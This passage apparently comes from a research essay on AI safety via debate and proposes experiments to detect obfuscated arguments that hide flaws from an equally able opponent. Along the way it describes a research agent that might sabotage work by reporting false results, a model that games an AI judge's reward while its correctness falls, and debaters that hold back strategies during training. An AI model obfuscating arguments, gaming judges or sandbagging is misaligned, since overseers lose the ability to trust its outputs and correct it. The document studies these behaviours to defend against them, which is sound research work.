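Guan and Hou conclude that rewards which favour honesty in theory may not produce honest behaviour when models learn by gradual updates. They call the problem structural, not merely a lack of scale. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because the prover hardly changed during training. An estimator that always outputs 50% should also be easy to beat, since under the original rules a prover that knew whether the last claim was true would gain 0.5 in the final round. The prover's failure to exploit the estimator suggests that it couldn't judge the claims, or that the rewards were too noisy to learn from. Guan and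 Hou write in the abstract that the models came to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but this is hard to reconcile with a prover that rarely earned a positive reward.

The prover's low reward is also ambiguous. It could mean that the protocol works well, since in theory a dishonest prover facing a good estimator earns almost nothing, or that the prover can't argue. The rambling subclaims and the estimates near 50% suggest that this prover can't argue.

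The trial therefore gives little information about obfuscation. To obfuscate, a prover has to produce subclaims that would support the main claim if they were true, and this prover usually couldn't. Guan and Hou acknowledge that they kept the debates shallow, planted no hidden flaws and had no measure of obfuscation, and that training failed even when nobody was trying to deceive. Arcadia Alignment has run debates with much stronger models, but lists protocols that repeatedly split problems into simpler subclaims as future work.

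Guan and Hou recommend simpler experiments before anyone tries again. Researchers should first check that the checking models agree with each other, that the subclaims follow from the claims above them, and that the estimator gives reliable probabilities for claims it hasn't seen. They should test the protocol on deep arguments with hidden flaws only after these checks succeed.

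## How to design an experiment that could reveal obfuscation

A developer who relied on debate to keep an AI system honest would need to know whether obfuscated arguments occur in practice. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case that depends heavily on the answer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Here the system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. The company uses debate to train the agent to be honest, and continues this training while the agent is in use.

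Nobody can check all the agent's answers directly, so the safety case compares the debate with an imaginary process that would take too much computation to run. In this process, the debaters write out every possible argument and counterargument, and a simulated human judge assesses every path through them. Buhl and colleagues name obfuscated arguments as the main reason a real debate might reach a different verdict. The full process would expose the flaw in such an argument, but debaters with limited computing power might never find it.

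They hope prover-estimator debate solves the problem, and would want a proof that it does. But they list whether obfuscated arguments "actually emerge as predicted" among the questions that need experiments. They note that most earlier experiments used simple protocols that did little to break claims down.

### What the experiment needs

Barnes and Christiano's description of an obfuscated argument implies most of what an experiment would need to reveal obfuscation, although they did not present it as an experimental design. The table separates what researchers have stated from what is only inferred.

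| Requirement | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The experimenter knows the right answer | Otherwise nobody can tell whether the argument is flawed | Stated by Irving and Askell |
| The experimenter knows which step is wrong | The experimenter can then score the opponent's search | Inference |
| Each flawed argument has a sound counterpart of similar length and style | The judge might otherwise reject all long arguments | The comparison comes from Barnes and Christiano, the matching is an inference |
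| The honest debater knows the answer by a route that doesn't reveal the flaw | An opponent who believes the conclusion won't search for a flaw | Inference from Barnes and Christiano's examples |
| The debaters are equally able | A weaker opponent might miss an easy flaw | Part of Barnes and Christiano's definition |
| There is room for long arguments | A few steps cannot hide a flaw | Barnes and Christiano's examples |
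| Checking the whole argument takes more work than the opponent can do | Otherwise the opponent simply checks everything | Inference |

An experiment could score the search for a flaw the way *FaithSieve* (2026) scores the checking of mathematical proofs. In that paper, a system reads a proof divided into steps and either accepts it or names the first wrong step. Binary accuracy measures how often the system correctly judges whether a proof is valid, and exact accuracy also requires it to name the right step. An opponent facing an obfuscated argument would have high binary accuracy, because it knows that the conclusion is false, but low exact accuracy.

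An argument's apparent length can mislead an experimenter. *Certify What You Plant* (2026) examines a set of logic problems whose stated proof lengths can differ from the lengths required. The longer proofs also rely more often on universal statements (claims about everything of some kind). At the same stated length, one such statement lowered the gpt-oss models' accuracy by 20 to 40 percentage points, so an experimenter could easily mistake the effect of these statements for an effect of length. The paper therefore constructs new problems in which every planted step is necessary and no shorter proof exists.

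An experiment on obfuscation should leave out deceptions that have no faulty step to plant. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a debater who shifts many probability estimates slightly in the same direction, each by too little for the opponent to challenge. The verdict can still be correct while the debater conveys something else to the judge. For example, someone arguing that a bridge is unsafe might choose evidence that hints at neglected maintenance. Holland and colleagues catch this by averaging the shifts over many rounds.

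The hardest requirement is probably that the honest debater should know the answer without having evidence that helps locate the error. A primality test meets this requirement in the RSA-2048 example because it shows that the number has factors without revealing them. Many other kinds of evidence don't meet it. Suppose that a simple logical proof, with no temporary assumptions, reaches a conclusion that doesn't follow, and the honest debater has a counterexample in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. The debater can look for a false line among those that directly support the conclusion, then among those that support that line, and so on. Eventually the debater reaches a false line that rests only on true ones, which is the flaw. An input that makes a program fail can similarly lead to the faulty code. The simplest solution is to tell the honest debater only that the conclusion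 is false.

To hide a flaw from the opponent, an argument must either have steps that each take real work to check or have far more steps than the opponent can get through. A hundred easy steps are not enough if the opponent is a model that can read them in seconds.

### Comparing the opponent with random search

Suppose that an experimenter prepares 200 arguments for false conclusions. Each has 100 steps, with one flaw at a random position. The opponent sees the whole argument, knows that the conclusion is false, and may choose ten steps for a full check. An opponent who chooses at random will find the flaw 10% of the time, or in about 20 of the 200 arguments. The standard error, which measures how much this rate would vary by chance, is

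$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{200}} \approx 0.021,$$

or about 2 percentage points.

If the opponent finds 24 flaws, or 12%, that is less than one standard error above the rate expected from random search. The opponent may have no idea where the flaws are, as we would expect if the arguments were obfuscated. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7.5% to 16.5%, so the opponent could still have a small advantage over random search. With 2,000 arguments, the standard error would be about 0.7 points, and 12% would be three standard errors above chance.

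If the opponent finds 120 flaws, or 60%, it clearly has some way of recognising them, and most of these arguments are not obfuscated. It may have missed the other 80 because it had a 60% chance on every argument, or because it recognised some flaws easily and guessed at the rest. To find out which, the experimenter can give those 80 arguments to a fresh copy of the same model, which has no memory of the first attempt. The copy should find about 48 of the flaws if all the arguments are equally hard, but only about eight if the opponent was guessing on these 80.

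The next measurement is how the amount of searching required grows with the length of the argument. The table gives the figures for an opponent who searches at random.

| Steps in the argument | Flaws found with ten checks | Standard error with 200 arguments | Average checks needed to find the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 2.8 points | 25.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.1 points | 50.5 |
| 200 | 5% | 1.5 points | 100.5 |
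| 400 | 2.5% | 1.1 points | 200.5 |

The last column assumes the opponent keeps checking steps until it finds the flaw and never checks the same step twice. As with branching arguments, if a real opponent's search grows at the predicted rate, it probably has no shortcut.

A low rate of finding flaws is informative only if the opponent searched for them. The experimenter should therefore read the opponent's reasoning and also test the opponent on some obvious flaws. If it can't find those, it is too weak or isn't searching, and its failure to find other flaws isn't evidence of obfuscation.

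### Whether judges can tell the arguments apart

An opponent's failure to find the flaw matters only if the judge can't tell in some other way that the argument is suspect. To test this, the experimenter pairs each flawed argument with a sound one. In the debate over each argument, the opponent says there must be a mistake somewhere. Judges estimate how likely each argument is to be sound, and the experimenter counts how often the sound argument in a pair gets the higher estimate, with ties counting as half. If judges can't tell the two apart, this will happen in about 50% of pairs, with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points for 200 pairs. Different people should judge the two arguments in a pair, because a judge who saw both could simply look for where they differ.

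The experiment needs sound arguments as well as flawed ones, because a judge can avoid every obfuscated argument by rejecting anything long and fragile, much as the prover-estimator debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues rejects unstable arguments. If all the arguments were flawed, the experiment would count every such rejection as a success.

Style needs to match because it can change verdicts by itself. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, generated 68 debates about four detective stories with known culprits. They rewrote one side's speeches in one of four ways:

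- making them longer
- adding jargon
- adding logical fallacies
- rearranging them to take advantage of the judge's first impression

The researchers rewrote only one side's speeches. That side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect, which let them separate the effect of the style from the effect of being right.

Among 369 people who each judged one debate, the changes moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). None of the four changes had a significant effect when tested separately. Liu and colleagues also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so an arbitrary difference in style may have a smaller effect. Still, an effect of 8.6 points could hide a real difference between flawed and sound arguments or create a false one. Obfuscation experiments could use the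 same method of changing only one feature of a debate.

### Showing the judge the flaw

In the decisive control, the experimenter points out the faulty step to judges who accepted a false conclusion and explains why that step fails. If the judges then reach the correct verdict, they could understand the flaw but had failed to find it. If they still accept the argument, an opponent might have lost even after finding the flaw.

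Naming the faulty step does not always let the judge confirm the fault. In the RSA-2048 example, the faulty step might be the claim that no prime factor lies below some number X. A judge can't confirm that this claim is false without seeing a factor. The experimenter would therefore have to use a smaller number, or one built from known primes, and show the judge the factor.

Some judges may also change their verdict just because someone has pointed to a step, much as two judges in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* often repeated what the critic said. The paper recommends an audit, before anyone relies on debate, of whether the critic spots errors better than the judge and whether the judge will check what the critic says.

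An obfuscation experiment can use false alarms to test whether judges understand the flaws they are shown or just defer to the experimenter. For some sound arguments, the experimenter names a correct step and gives a plausible but mistaken objection to it. Suppose judges reject 90% of flawed arguments after seeing the real flaw. If they also reject 85% of sound arguments after a false alarm, they are mostly deferring to the experimenter. If they reject only 15%, they probably understand the explanations.

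The opponent's search and the judge's response together suggest why a wrong verdict occurred:

| Opponent's search | Verdict after the judge sees the flaw | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No better than random | Correct | The flaw was too hard to find, as in an obfuscated argument |
| No better than random | Still wrong | The flaw was hard to find, and the judge couldn't understand it or was biased |
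| Usually finds the flaw | Correct | The opponent explained the flaw badly or had too little space |
| Usually finds the flaw | Still wrong | The judge couldn't understand the flaw or was biased |

### Judge errors that resemble obfuscation

Without these measurements, researchers can easily mistake a judge's systematic errors for obfuscation. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training, but debaters can learn to exploit errors that always favour the same kind of argument. Carro and colleagues cite work by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata showing that such errors could let dishonest debaters win.

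In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), a small model trained on school mathematics problems with an AI judge's approval as its reward and no opponent. With one judge, the share of answers to new problems that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. In a run with a larger model and a stronger judge, one accepted solution correctly found that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Anyone who redoes the addition will find the error, so this was not an obfuscated argument, but researchers who recorded only the judge's verdicts couldn't know that.

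Using several AI judges may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that their errors are systematic, and that many models share training data and belong to the same families. Several judges can therefore agree because they make the same mistake. Carro and colleagues saw this in panels of copies of one model. When most of the copies adopted the same false belief, majority voting preserved the error, and larger panels did no better.

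The comparison with random search should come first because it avoids this problem. The experimenter scores it against the known location of the flaw, without a judge. If the opponent usually finds the flaw, the arguments aren't obfuscated, whatever the judges decide.

### Four possible settings

The 2020 physics questions are the obvious place to begin, but other material may be easier to control.

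| Setting | How the experimenter knows where the flaw is | Sound counterpart | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics questions | Experts find it | Experts write one | Few examples, and experts may miss the flaw |
| Long proofs with machine-checked versions | A proof checker finds it | The original proof | A debater able to run code could build a checker |
| Large codebases with known errors | A later correction shows it | The corrected code | Both versions may contain unknown errors |
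| A hidden corpus too large for the debaters to read in full | The experimenter plants a passage | The same corpus without the passage | The task may depend more on search than on reasoning |

**Physics questions** resemble the debates in which people first ran into obfuscated arguments, and they draw on intuition that experts can't easily put into words. But the experimenter may have no answer key, as with Barnes's argument about the pipes. Experts would then have to agree on which step is faulty in each flawed argument and that each sound argument has none, which would be slow for 200 pairs.

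A proof checker can automatically check each step of a proof. An experimenter can take a sound proof, make one step false, and carry the change through to the end. Every later step then follows correctly from something false, and the experimenter can confirm that the new conclusion is false too.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) provides much of what this experiment needs. Its 15 tasks involve writing, checking and repairing proofs in simple formal notation, and its checker ignores small slips in notation and identifies the first substantive error. In tests of 24 models, the models often wrote proofs containing an inference that they rejected when they saw it by itself. So an opponent in a debate could plausibly miss a flaw in a long proof that would be obvious once somebody pointed to it.

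Arkoudas and Batzoglou consider it infeasible for a model to build a complete proof checker in the middle of a reasoning task. An agent that can run code might manage it, so the debaters should work without tools. The proofs would also have to be long enough to challenge current models. On the problems constructed for *Certify What You Plant*, the open model gpt-oss-120B solved nearly all those with short proofs and almost none with long ones, and more reasoning effort barely helped. Among problems with fewer than 15 premises, accuracy fell from 58% when the proof needed at most seven steps to 17% when it needed at least 13. These figures are for solving problems, not locating a flaw, and longer proofs will probably be needed to challenge stronger models.

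The 976 competition problems in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* call for short programs. A large codebase has more places to hide an error, and its history may include both the faulty code and the correction. The experimenter would tell the honest debater that the software breaks some requirement, but not which input exposes the error. If the code is public, a model may remember the correction from its training data. Using private code, or planting errors in recent code, would avoid this.

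**A very large corpus.** Suppose again that one passage in a million disproves the dishonest answer, but this time the experimenter planted it. If the opponent can read only a thousand passages, even an opponent ten times as good as random search would find the planted passage in only about two of 200 trials, too few for a reliable comparison. If the opponent can read 100,000, random search will find it in 10% of trials, as in the worked example.

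Machine-checked proofs look like the best place to start because they make it easy to locate a flaw exactly and to produce a sound counterpart, and the experimenter can change their length without changing much else. The results might not carry over to less formal arguments. Buhl and colleagues express the same doubt about trial debates in mathematics, which they would use to compare human judgement with known answers. A second experiment with code or physics would help show whether a result holds beyond proofs.

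### From planted arguments to trained debaters

An experiment with planted flaws can show that obfuscated arguments exist and that an equally able opponent can't refute them. It doesn't test whether a debater rewarded for winning would learn to produce them.

Researchers could approach the second question in stages. They could first plant flaws themselves, then give a model Barnes and Christiano's recipe and ask it to build arguments for false conclusions. The model wouldn't need to know where the flaws were, as long as the researchers could check every step. If opponents found the flaws in the model's arguments much more easily than the planted ones, the recipe would be harder to follow than it looks.

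The next step is to train debaters to win without showing them any obfuscated arguments. During training, the experimenter regularly saves a copy of the debater and tests whether it can find the flaws in arguments by an equally trained debater. If its success rate falls towards that of random search while judges accept more false conclusions, the debaters have probably learned to obfuscate. Debaters need to be able to write longer arguments, but judges must not reward length itself. Kenton and colleagues limited the length of critiques because of this problem.

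The debaters also need a reason to defend false conclusions. Kenton and colleagues wrote a prompt for a critic whose goal is always to produce the wrong verdict, by defending wrong solutions and inventing flaws in correct ones. An obfuscation experiment would need a proposer with a similar goal and a reward for achieving it, because in their experiments the proposer that was told to be wrong learned to ignore the instruction.

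A control that Wang used, repeating the training with the true answers as the reward, would help to interpret the results. With this reward, the larger of Wang's two models improved by 5.4 percentage points on new problems, more than it had under any of the AI judges. A weak model or a poor training method therefore can't be the only reason it improved so little under the judges. The smaller model made no detectable progress even with the true answers, so its results don't support the same conclusion. In an obfuscation experiment, a similar control would show whether arguments become longer and harder to check simply because training encourages more reasoning.

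Buhl and colleagues suggest another test, meant to check whether a debater held back from good strategies during training. They would keep one debater, Alice, fixed and continue to train her opponent, Bob. If Alice's reward doesn't fall much, there is less reason to suspect that she held back. The same procedure could test an apparent case of obfuscation. If Bob soon learns to find the flaws in Alice's arguments, they had only exploited a gap in his training. If he still does no better than random search, the case for obfuscation becomes much stronger.

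A failure to find obfuscation would be harder to interpret, because the model may never have tried it. Buhl and colleagues have no guarantee against this, which they call a major gap in their safety case. One partial solution is to start with a model that has seen planted obfuscated arguments and occasionally imitates them. If training makes these arguments rarer even though they help the model win, the training is probably flawed. But if they become rarer because opponents have learned to refute them, that is evidence in debate's favour.

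### Are planted flaws realistic?

A flaw that an experimenter plants may be unlike any mistake a model would make. One reply is that the AI-written proofs examined so far often go wrong in a similar way. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes eight fluent proofs that each failed through "premise smuggling", or slipping in an assumption without justifying it. The rest of each proof depended on a few such assumptions.

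Eight proofs are a small sample, and the paper doesn't show that an equally able opponent would struggle to find their errors. But the proofs suggest that rare, local flaws occur naturally. The errors that Arkoudas and Batzoglou collected would be even more useful, because the checker has already located them and the models that made them can often recognise them when shown them in isolation.

An experimenter could therefore mix natural and planted flaws in arguments of the same length. If the opponent finds 12% of both, the planted flaws are a reasonable substitute for natural ones. If it finds 12% of the planted flaws and 60% of the natural ones, the experiment shows that obfuscated arguments are possible, but not that models produce them without trying.

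### Stronger models

Better models will probably soon find many of the planted flaws that today's models miss, and any particular set of arguments will go out of date. But stronger models will also write the arguments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites Saunders and colleagues, who found that larger models are better critics but also write answers that are harder to criticise. It also cites Engels and colleagues, who found that oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger, in debate and in three other games.

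An experimenter should therefore repeat the test with each generation of models, using the same model on both sides and longer arguments when necessary, to see whether the opponent's advantage over random search grows. If it grows even as the arguments get longer, obfuscation may become less of a problem. If a stronger opponent beats random search on old arguments but not on those written by an equally strong model, obfuscation is still a problem for longer or harder arguments.

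### Where human judges are needed

People are needed to test whether judges can tell flawed arguments from sound ones, and whether seeing the flaw corrects their verdicts. They aren't needed for the flaw-location tests or most of the training. AI judges can help try out the materials, but experiments by Carro and colleagues suggest that results for one kind of judge may be weak evidence about the other.

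Human judges need not be very expensive. Liu and colleagues paid participants the equivalent of $18 an hour. If each argument took an hour to judge, one judgment on each of 200 flawed and 200 sound arguments would cost $7,200 in basic pay. Showing the same people the real flaws and false alarms afterwards would add a little to the cost. Liu and colleagues also paid a bonus for correct verdicts, and they asked about bias only after participants had decided, so that the questions wouldn't prompt them to look for it. An obfuscation experiment should likewise ask judges where they thought the flaw was only after they have given their verdict.

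Judges should first pass a test on single steps of an argument, shown out of context. If a judge can't recognise a bad inference on its own, their failure to catch it in a full argument won't show whether it was hard to find. But judges shouldn't be expert enough to check the whole argument themselves, because debate would then have nothing to add.
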